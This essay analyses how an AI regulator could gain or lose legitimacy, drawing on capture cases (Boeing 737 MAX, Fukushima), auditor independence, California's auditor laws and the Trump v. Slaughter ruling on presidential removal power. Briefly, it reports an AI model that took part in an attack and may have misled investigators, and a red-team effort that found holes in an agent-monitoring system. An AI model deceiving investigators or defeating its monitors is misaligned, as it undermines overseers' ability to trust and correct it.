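The court model suits an AI body badly. Courts' goodwill depends on symbols and on lessons people learn early in life, and an agency can't simply buy these. Respect for the rule of law could help if people saw the agency as applying law, which is another reason to give it a clear statute. But values-based regeneration restores an attitude people already had, and most people have no settled opinion of an AI agency, so there might be nothing to restore after a bad first order.

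The Court's recent decline is more instructive than its earlier success. If Davis and Hitt are right, an AI agency can keep public support after an unpopular order as long as the same side doesn't lose every time. Avoiding that pattern could be difficult in the United States, where confidence in the government as an AI regulator already shifts with the party in power. Critics of the Fable 5 order suspected the administration of punishing a company it disliked. A few more orders against companies associated with one political side might divide the public over the agency itself.

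The losing side's reaction may also affect public support. Davis and Hitt suggest that Al Gore helped protect the Court in 2000 by publicly accepting a ruling he strongly disagreed with. Anthropic complied with the Fable 5 order but publicly disputed the government's reasons. It was entitled to do so, and its tests gave the public useful evidence, but a company that lost after a fair hearing might be more willing to accept the result, as Gore did.

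The FDA is a better model, because it earned its reputation through its work. It was far less powerful before thalidomide than after it, and Kelsey's well-documented success in keeping the drug off the US market gave the agency decades of credibility. An AI agency might get a similar chance if it blocked a model that went on to do harm in a country that allowed it. But it could hardly plan for this, and the harm might spread to its own country. An easier way to build a record would be to publish test results that other laboratories can reproduce.

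An agency that orders AI models already in use to be shut down would face a different balance of blame, however. A drug regulator draws little blame for delay because it mostly decides about products that nobody uses yet. The AI agency would face millions of users who, like the Avastin patients, know exactly what they have lost. If a missed hazard happened, the public might mainly blame the developer. If a false alarm therefore drew three times as much blame as a missed hazard, the same reasoning as before implies that an official who wanted to avoid blame would stop a model only if it were more than 75% likely to be dangerous. A single disaster could reverse this, but the agency might well do too little until one happened.

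### The case for approving AI like drugs

The difference in blame is a good argument for drug-style approval, under which a company would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would decide before people depended on the model, so a refusal would anger fewer of them. The company would have to produce the evidence, and the regulator would not have to justify a sudden order with facts it could not disclose. Regularly approving models would also give the regulator a record of more than bans, which might make up for some of the trust it loses by banning others.

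In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a simple form of approval fits advanced AI poorly. It is hard to define the product when many firms adapt one model for different uses. Nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to test for them as a trial tests a drug, and the harm may spread well beyond the people who use the model. They think experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of these problems.

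Weak tests may be the most serious of these problems for the agency's legitimacy. When a regulator approves a product, it tells the public that the product is acceptably safe, and the FDA can usually point to controlled trials in support. If an AI agency approved a model using much less reliable tests and the model caused a disaster, the agency would share the blame, as the FDA did with Vioxx. Unlike the FDA, which had earlier refused to approve thalidomide, it would have no past success to help it keep public trust. It might also be reluctant to withdraw the model, because doing so would expose its own mistake. Separating the officials who approve models from those who can withdraw them would reduce that reluctance, though the public would probably still hold the whole agency responsible.

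Requiring approval for AI models could also cause delays like those in drug reviews, and the people harmed would again be hard to identify. If AI can speed up medical research, for example, people might die because a better model was delayed by a year, and nobody could count them. The AIDS activists who pushed for faster drug reviews in the 1980s were patients who bore the risks of both delay and dangerous drugs. The most organised opponents of slow AI reviews would probably be the companies whose models were waiting, and they would also have much of the data and expertise that the agency needed to judge those models.

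## How a regulator comes to serve the industry it polices

A regulator that depends on AI developers for data and expertise may come to see AI models the way the developers do, which is one route to capture. Suspicion of capture can hurt a regulator more than an unpopular order. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, kept its powers after it banned ChatGPT, but accusations that it was too close to politicians and companies led its staff to demand that the board resign.

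AI oversight is too new to show how a regulator comes to serve its industry, so the best evidence comes from older industries such as aviation. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA let Boeing approve much of its own work on the 737 MAX.

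### Three accounts of capture

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. Public anger about an industry builds, often for many years, until lawmakers create a commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced. As it matures, the public loses interest and only the companies still follow its work closely, so it begins to act more like the industry's manager than its policeman. In old age it mostly protects established companies and its own routines. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that the comparison with ageing is misleading because people grow old without being attacked, while a commission changes sides because the companies have defeated it.

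The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that most regulation served the industry from the start. He described companies offering politicians votes and money in return for subsidies, fixed prices or protection from competitors. The public usually loses because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 50 million customers $2 each and brings five companies $20 million each. Few customers would write a letter over $2, but the companies would hire lobbyists. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese considers Stigler's paper enormously influential but says that some of its language exaggerates the power of business.

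Weingast (1978) tested theories of regulatory capture against the budgets that Congress gave several agencies. The budgets showed the influence of groups other than producers, which counted against both the life-cycle theory and the theory that industries design regulation as a cartel. Weingast called these results tentative.

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, commentators blamed capture for nearly every regulatory failure. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) called for better proof. They argued that anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest was, specifically enough for others to dispute it. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that companies benefited isn't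 enough, since a rule that serves the public may also suit some companies.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, but the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted this letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture.

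They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains from regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Stigler worried about capture that produces rules to keep out new competitors, whereas "corrosive" capture weakens rules or their enforcement. Both could happen with AI. A licence that only the leading developers could afford would shield them from competition, and an evaluator that overlooked their models' faults would weaken enforcement.

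Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires proof that the industry intended it, but companies rarely put such plans in writing. Carpenter and Moss accept that the test may miss some real cases. The public is unlikely to apply such a strict test, and may stop trusting a body merely because its officials seem too friendly with the industry.

### The channels of influence

Information is the most basic channel of industry influence, because a regulator can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. A company may conceal a fault, but it can also shape decisions honestly by choosing which tests to run and how to present the results. Officials without the expertise to check the company's analysis may have little choice but to accept it.

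People also move between regulators and the industry. Regulators who hope for a well-paid industry job may avoid making enemies there, and former industry employees may sympathise with old colleagues. The prospect of an industry job can also make regulators stricter, since an official who catches difficult problems gains a reputation that companies will pay for. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured the industry and joined a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in such cases but unproven.

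Industry funding affects oversight most when a company can choose whom it pays. Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but they cannot seek US approval from a cheaper or more lenient agency, whereas a company that hires its own auditor can switch to another. When a regulator delegates testing to a company, the employees who check the product depend for pay and promotion on an employer that wants it approved.

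A shared outlook is the hardest kind of industry influence to detect. Regulators and company staff who work together for years may come to use the same vocabulary and worry about the same problems, so a regulator can start to favour the industry without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if companies deliberately set out to shape the regulator's thinking and the public suffers as a result.

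### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

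The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to do part of its certification work, because it lacks the staff to check every component itself. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing chose and managed these employees. Investigators for the US House transportation committee later obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

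Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also had a strong reason to keep pilot training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

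After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after dozens of other countries had acted. It cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The agency already had some evidence of the danger from its own estimate, although waiting for evidence is a reasonable principle.

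The evidence for capture is mixed under Carpenter and Moss's tests. Boeing's deception counts against complete capture, because a company has no need to lie to a regulator that already serves it. The lobbying is stronger evidence of intent. Manufacturers including Boeing had pressed Congress for more delegation, and a law extending it took effect a few weeks before the first crash. Flying remained very safe overall, so if this was capture, it was the weak, corrosive kind.

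The scandal made the FAA stricter. The agency kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, and in December 2020 Congress gave it more control over the Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. It then limited how many 737s Boeing could build.

Foreign regulators did not immediately trust the FAA again. Many had relied heavily on its certification, but the European regulator did its own review and test flights before it cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until 2023.

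Passengers seem to have been less worried. In an AP-NORC poll from January 2024, just after the Alaska Airlines incident, 71% of Americans called air travel very or somewhat safe. The figure was 64% in February 2025, shortly after a collision near Washington killed 67 people. But these questions were about flying, which people may consider safe because of pilots and airlines. No known poll measured the same people's views of the FAA before and after the MAX crashes.

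### Japan's nuclear regulators

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials could move between jobs regulating reactors and jobs promoting them. In 2011 the ministry reported that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs at power companies over the previous half-century. NISA had also asked power companies to bring supporters to public meetings about nuclear energy.

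In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but it reported this estimate to the regulator, NISA, only four days before the disaster. A commission appointed by parliament found that NISA had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut the plant's power. The commission called the accident man-made and said the regulators had been captured, partly because the power companies knew much more than the officials who supervised them.

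In September 2012, Japan replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is separate from the economy ministry. Parliament must approve the appointment of its five commissioners, who serve fixed terms, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The institution changed much more than its personnel, since many of the staff came from NISA. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the NRA in 2016 and praised its independence, but said it needed more technical competence and better inspections.

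The NRA has been much stricter than NISA. It introduced tougher standards in 2013, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down because its operator missed a deadline for building defences against terrorism. The following year the NRA barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after serious security failures, and kept the ban until December 2023. By the end of 2024 it had approved 17 reactors, and 14 of them had restarted.

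Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority did not formally refuse a reactor until November 2024, when it rejected Tsuruga 2 because an active fault might run beneath it. The operator had also rewritten geological data in its application. One refusal in twelve years is an incomplete measure of the regulator's strictness, since companies had closed about ten older reactors outside Fukushima, often because upgrades would have been too expensive.

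The public was slower to change its mind. Two district courts, in 2015 and 2016, blocked reactors that the NRA had approved, and one judge called its standards too loose. A different judge at the first court lifted that court's order eight months later, and a higher court overturned the second order in 2017. In February 2023, a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a majority in favour of restarts for the first time since the accident, by 51% to 42%. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, which probably explains the change better than new confidence in the regulator.

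After the NRA had approved restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant and lifted its ban on TEPCO, the plant's home prefecture, Niigata, surveyed residents. In the October 2025 survey, 60% thought the conditions for restarting had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. Some of these concerns were about evacuation plans, which the NRA doesn't approve, so the survey doesn't directly measure trust in the regulator. But after thirteen years of tougher regulation, most residents still did not consider the NRA's approval enough.

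Strictness may return faster than trust because the authority can change its rules at once, while residents have to infer from a few visible decisions whether those rules work. Residents also had to trust TEPCO, and replacing the regulator did not improve the company's reputation.

### Is decline inevitable?

These histories fit Bernstein's timetable badly. NISA was ten years old when the Fukushima reactors melted down, and nothing suggests that it ever regulated zealously in its early years. Its position inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power made it weak from the start. The NRA issued its first refusal in its thirteenth year. An old regulator can also become strict again, as the FAA did when it was over 60 and reacted to the Alaska Airlines incident much faster than it had to the MAX crashes.

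But Bernstein was right that public attention fades. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a task it had taken away in 2019. In 2023 the NRA supported a change that lets some reactors run for more than 60 years, though one of its five commissioners voted against it, an unusual public split. Boeing may have earned back some responsibility, and the reactors may be safe for longer, but outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adjustment from the beginning of another decline.

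Both regulators became stricter only after disasters, which are also why their cases are famous. Regulators that stayed strict and prevented accidents attract far less study, so the famous cases probably make capture seem more common than it is. Still, these cases suggest that a regulator's design matters more than its age. An AI regulator could be weak within its first year if it sat in a department responsible for winning a technological race, or if it had to rely on developers for all its testing.

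### Evaluators that depend on AI developers

Third-party AI evaluators are exposed to most of these channels from the start. They need developers' permission to examine unreleased models, and they recruit from a small pool of specialists. Fortune (2026) noted in August that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI systems is inside the companies that build these systems.

Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told California's Senate in the autumn of 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which might otherwise stop working with them, according to the news site CalMatters. This is one employee's testimony, and the quoted remark includes no example of METR softening a report. But his account is more convincing than the same complaint from a competitor, because he was describing a weakness on his own side.

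Soft pressure could affect even an evaluator who cares only about safety. Suppose publishing a criticism would do an amount of good *h*, but there is a probability *q* that the developer would then end cooperation and prevent future reviews worth *v*. The evaluator gains by publishing only if

h > q × v

Suppose an evaluator values future reviews of a developer's systems at 100 units, and publishing a criticism carries a 10% risk of losing them. The expected loss is 10 units, so the evaluator would publish a finding it values at 50 and withhold one it values at 5. It would still report serious dangers but leave out minor faults, which may together show that a company is careless. This can happen without any developer making a threat, so it might fail Carpenter and Moss's test of intent for regulatory capture and still leave the public with reports that are too favourable.

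METR tries to limit industry influence by relying on donations and requiring itself to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to their models, and a large investigation can make that help hard to refuse. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI services, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

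The inquiry also needed an AI model to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They said so publicly and still produced a report that embarrassed OpenAI, so depending on OpenAI did not silence them. A less cooperative company could have made the investigation much harder by offering no help.

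Public authorities can also depend on the companies they oversee. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic agreed to supply computing power for the government's tests. The European Union has given its experts a better legal position. TNW reports that the EU set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. If they find that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can issue an alert that activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. Their access therefore depends less on a company's goodwill, although someone still has to pay for the computing.

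### Why evaluators want to be close

An evaluator with no ties to developers might know too little about their models. Someone who can use only the public version of a model can't inspect the company's internal monitoring or find out how an unreleased model behaved during training. Japan's experience supports this objection, since the parliamentary commission blamed NISA's ignorance as well as its loyalties.

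Close access has already produced useful criticism. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. They could hardly have done this from outside the company. METR has also published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

Regulators of older industries have tried to keep inspectors close to the companies they inspect but independent of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, pays them itself and moves them on after several years so that they don't become too attached to the people there. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also based supervisors at large banks, and in 2009 it asked the finance professor David Beim to examine why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis.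 His report described these supervisors as too deferential, and one employee he interviewed claimed to have seen capture begin within three weeks.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could see how decisions are made, which a test of a finished model can't reveal. They would also spend their working days with the people they were judging. Their independence would depend largely on whether they can publish without the company's consent and whether the company can remove them. If it can, they would face the same pressure that Saurous described.

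Anthropic's own proposals for legislation deal with part of this problem. The proposals, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, give them access to its unredacted risk reports, and leave them largely free to publish criticism, including of how the company treated them. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single company. It is unclear how far the voluntary pledges will follow these terms.

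The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September also provides for outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could be useful if the company must publish the auditor's findings and can't easily replace the auditor. Without those protections, the accord might satisfy the demand for supervision of AI companies without providing much of it, as Olney hoped the commission would do for the railroads.

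### California's laws on AI auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 to make AI auditing more professional. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits that the law covers. Later that month Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster and to study whether independent monitors should work inside AI companies, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

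Both bills changed considerably in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) summarise the successive versions.

| Question | An earlier draft | The final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria for expert auditors? | A seven-member commission with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI | A state agency, advised by groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies |
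| When may auditors take a job with a company they audit? | 12 months after the audit | Once the audit is over |
| May they audit a recent employer? | Not within 12 months of working for it | Not if the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence |
| Does a good result protect the company in court? | Courts would presume that it took reasonable care, unless shown otherwise | The audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case |

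The new employment rule is weaker because it lets an auditor start work for a company right after giving it a favourable report, as long as they didn't discuss the job during the audit. The change on liability probably reduces the danger of capture, because under the early draft a certifier's approval would have protected companies from lawsuits, giving them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

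The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a company pay its auditor at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. This stops a company from buying one favourable report, but an auditor might still be lenient to get hired again. The law also doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so the public may mostly see audits of companies that expected to do well. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 and passed a bill that requires yearly independent audits of large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but their support, like Olney's letter, doesn't by itself prove capture.

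An expert panel appointed by Newsom, which also proposed emergency shutdown powers, wants California to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who aren't independent enough. According to CalMatters, it asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Assigning auditors would reduce *q* in the earlier calculation, because a developer could no longer punish a critical auditor by hiring another.

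An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that auditors favor the companies that choose and pay them. Polluting factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that pollution was within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

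The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than the dangers of an AI model. To recheck an AI audit, the state would need a second team with the same access and enough skill to notice what the first team missed, and for now most people with that skill work for the developers.

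## How governments take control of independent bodies

Freeing a regulator from the companies it polices can leave it more dependent on politicians. In the Gujarat experiment, a central fund paid the auditors. This stopped factories from using money to influence them, but gave more influence to whoever controlled the fund. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court removed the main legal barrier to presidential control of the commissions that regulate much of American business. Any new federal agency with the power to stop an AI system would almost certainly answer to the president.

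### Six levers

Appointing members is the slowest way to take control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has five members with five-year terms, and one term ends each June. A president who takes office in January and relies on expiring terms needs about two and a half years to choose a majority.

A government that dismisses officials does not have to wait for their terms to end. On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029, without stating a cause. Hanson said this broke the law and long-standing precedent. A White House spokeswoman responded that organisations are more effective when their leaders work toward the same goals. Counting dismissals understates the pressure on officials, because the threat of dismissal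 alone may deter them from issuing a stop order.

Governments can also withhold money from an independent body. Congress tried to prevent this at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, by letting it draw funds from the Federal Reserve instead of asking lawmakers each year. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who was both the bureau's acting director and the president's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter.

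Governments can change a body's purpose by changing its mandate. Three weeks before dismissing Hanson, Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its safety rules. Reorganisation can leave a body intact but give its work to others, as when Italy gave the main role in supervising AI to other agencies instead of its data protection authority. Public pressure is the easiest method to use, because a president can attack an agency's decisions without any formal power over it.

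### Why legal protection is not enough

A law that blocks one way of controlling an agency may fail when a government uses another. The funding of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was protected from Congress, but the bureau's own director could still restrict it, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will. Once a president can choose and dismiss the head of an agency, most of the agency's other protections depend on someone who needs the president's approval.

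The president has always been able to fire the FDA's commissioner at will, but the agency's reputation made interference politically risky. Legal protection also makes interference harder, because it forces a government to prove misconduct or go to court. A new AI agency would have no reputation to protect it, so it would need legal protection more than the FDA does.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

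In 1933 President Franklin D. Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for his salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this limit on removal. It reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so the president had no right to control it. Congress relied on this ruling to protect the heads of dozens of other agencies from dismissal without cause.

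Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president needs subordinates because nobody can carry out all the laws alone, and that he can be responsible for them only if he can remove them. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789 and that the Court had confirmed it in 1926, when it let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. He considered *Humphrey's Executor* the exception, and said later cases had already abandoned its claim that the FTC exercised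 no executive power.

Roberts then considered the FTC's powers to make rules with the force of law, decide cases against companies in its own proceedings and sue them in federal court. He called all three executive and stated the broad principle that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" Congress's instructions against private parties.

The ruling left open whether the Federal Reserve was different, but a second ruling that day mostly settled the question. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms. The Court held, five to four, that he could remove a governor only for cause. It also said that Cook was entitled to a hearing and evidence before being removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026). The majority relied on a tradition of protected central banking dating to the country's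 early years.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the FTC decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Her main objections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), were that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal of this kind, that the delegates who wrote it did not debate the subject, and that early lawyers disagreed about it. She also asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should escape the rule. Roberts gave a historical answer. The question is hard to answer on policy grounds, because a president who manipulates a safety regulator could do as much damage as one who manipulates interest rates.

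### What remains possible for an AI regulator

The power to issue stop orders would remove the protection from dismissal that an AI agency's leaders might otherwise have. An agency that orders a company to withdraw a model is enforcing a law against a private party, so under the ruling the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The historical exception would not help, because AI regulation has no long tradition of independence, as Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, points out in The Korea Times. He concludes that a non-partisan expert regulator has become "functionally impossible".

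The Court acknowledged that some bodies have only powers "of an investigative and informative nature" and may be helping Congress. It didn't decide how far Congress could protect them, but a laboratory that tested models and reported to lawmakers would have a better case for protection than a regulator. Congress could then give the testing to a protected body and the stop orders to a department under the president. The president could still ignore the laboratory's findings, but the public would know that he had. The ruling doesn't cover state agencies, such as the one that will recognise AI auditors in California, because it concerns only the president's powers.

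The ruling also changes less than it seems to. The Fable 5 order came from the Commerce Department, whose secretary presidents could always dismiss. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, is also part of an ordinary executive department. The ruling mainly rules out an AI regulator whose leaders are protected from dismissal, which the United States had not yet tried.

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. Congress could require an agency to follow set procedures, or to have a minimum number of members present before it acts. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes for any order would give the minority a veto. A president could dismiss the two minority members, but the remaining three could not then issue any orders.

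These rules protect companies against politically motivated stop orders much better than they protect the public against inaction. A president who wants the agency to leave a favoured company alone can dismiss so many members that it can no longer act. Even without dismissals, a four-vote rule would make urgent orders harder to issue. Inaction would be the greater danger for the many Americans who think the government does too little about AI.

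The agency's scientists might also lose their job protection. Mukunda describes a rule, completed in February 2026 and challenged in court, that lets the administration remove job protection from about 50,000 career officials who influence policy. A tester who found a favoured company's model unsafe might be among them. The administrative law scholar Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the language of *Slaughter* was "exceptionally broad" and included no exception for civil servants. However, the Court did not rule on civil servants, and other precedents still protect them.

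Politics may matter as much as law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm elections. They can hold hearings on AI from January 2027, but they would need two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber to override a veto. If everyone votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. A new AI agency would therefore need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

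### The case for elected control

Writing for the majority in *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that presidential control makes government legitimate. When officials use power badly, he wrote, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a president can't dismiss the officials responsible, he can truthfully say that the decision wasn't his, and voters can't punish the officials themselves.

Roberts also denied that independent agencies are free of politics. Cutting an agency off from the president tends to make it more dependent on Congress, which controls its budget and can summon its leaders. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in his concurring opinion that Humphrey, the official the law protected in the original case, seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close ties with timber companies that the FTC had investigated.

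The argument is strong for AI, because consent is the hardest of Beetham's three levels for an unelected regulator to satisfy, and a president who answers for the regulator's decisions at an election comes closer. Someone who loses an AI medical assistant or companion chatbot to a stop order could at least vote against the president.

A presidential election is a poor way to judge an independent body. Voters choose between two candidates on the economy, immigration, war and much else, and a second-term president won't face them again. The members of Congress who wrote the limits on dismissal had also won elections. An elected government may want an expert body to have some distance from the next election, to guard against the government's own later temptations.

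Roberts's argument also depends on voters being able to see who decided. If a president openly orders an agency to release a model, voters can blame him for it. The argument gives much less support to a president whose staff quietly influence the agency's findings, because he then has control without being blamed for the result.

### What political pressure did to central banks

What happens when politicians gain control of an expert body has been measured best in central banks. Politicians often want lower interest rates before an election, and the resulting inflation may arrive after it. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower economic growth. This doesn't prove that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen objected that countries where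 powerful groups dislike inflation are also more likely to protect their central banks.

A year earlier, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had compared central banks' legal independence with their independence in practice across 72 countries. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where frequent replacement of the bank's governor was associated with higher inflation. In developing countries, a governor's actual time in office was a better guide to independence than the term set by law. Later work by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found that high inflation also makes governors more likely to lose their jobs, so frequent replacement is partly a result of inflation.

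Turkey is a recent example. A 2001 law gave its central bank control over interest rates, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high rates cause inflation, replaced the governor three times between July 2019 and March 2021. In late 2021 the bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14%, although prices were already rising fast. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Expensive energy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine contributed, but few other countries had inflation close to that level.

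Political pressure can influence an independent body even when no one is dismissed. Thomas Drechsel used archival records to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. President Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and Drechsel used this well-documented case to identify similar pressure at other times. He estimated that such pressure raised prices strongly and for years without raising output. Francesco Bianchi and his colleagues studied how investors' expectations changed in the minutes around Donald Trump's first-term tweets criticising the Federal Reserve. Investors came to expect lower interest rates, which suggests that they thought the pressure might succeed.

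Legal independence does not guarantee that the public will trust a body or see it as neutral. Pei Kuang, Michael Weber and Shihan Xie surveyed more than 5,000 American consumers and found that most Republicans thought the Federal Reserve favoured Democrats, while most Democrats thought it favoured Republicans. People who believed it leaned towards their own side trusted it more and expected lower inflation, so a president who took it over might please some of his own supporters. The European Central Bank has some of the strongest legal protection in the world, but during the euro crisis more Europeans came to distrust it than to trust it.

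An AI regulator would lack one safeguard that central banks have. Official statistics show inflation every month, so a government that damages the bank can't hide the result for long. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the danger from AI, so a politically controlled regulator could approve unsafe models for years before an accident exposed the problem.

### Trust in the CDC, by party

A public health agency such as the CDC resembles an AI safety body more than a central bank does, because it assesses dangers that most people can't judge for themselves. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and chose their replacements. In August the administration dismissed the agency's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told the Senate that Kennedy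 had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Two acting directors followed, and in January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for all children.

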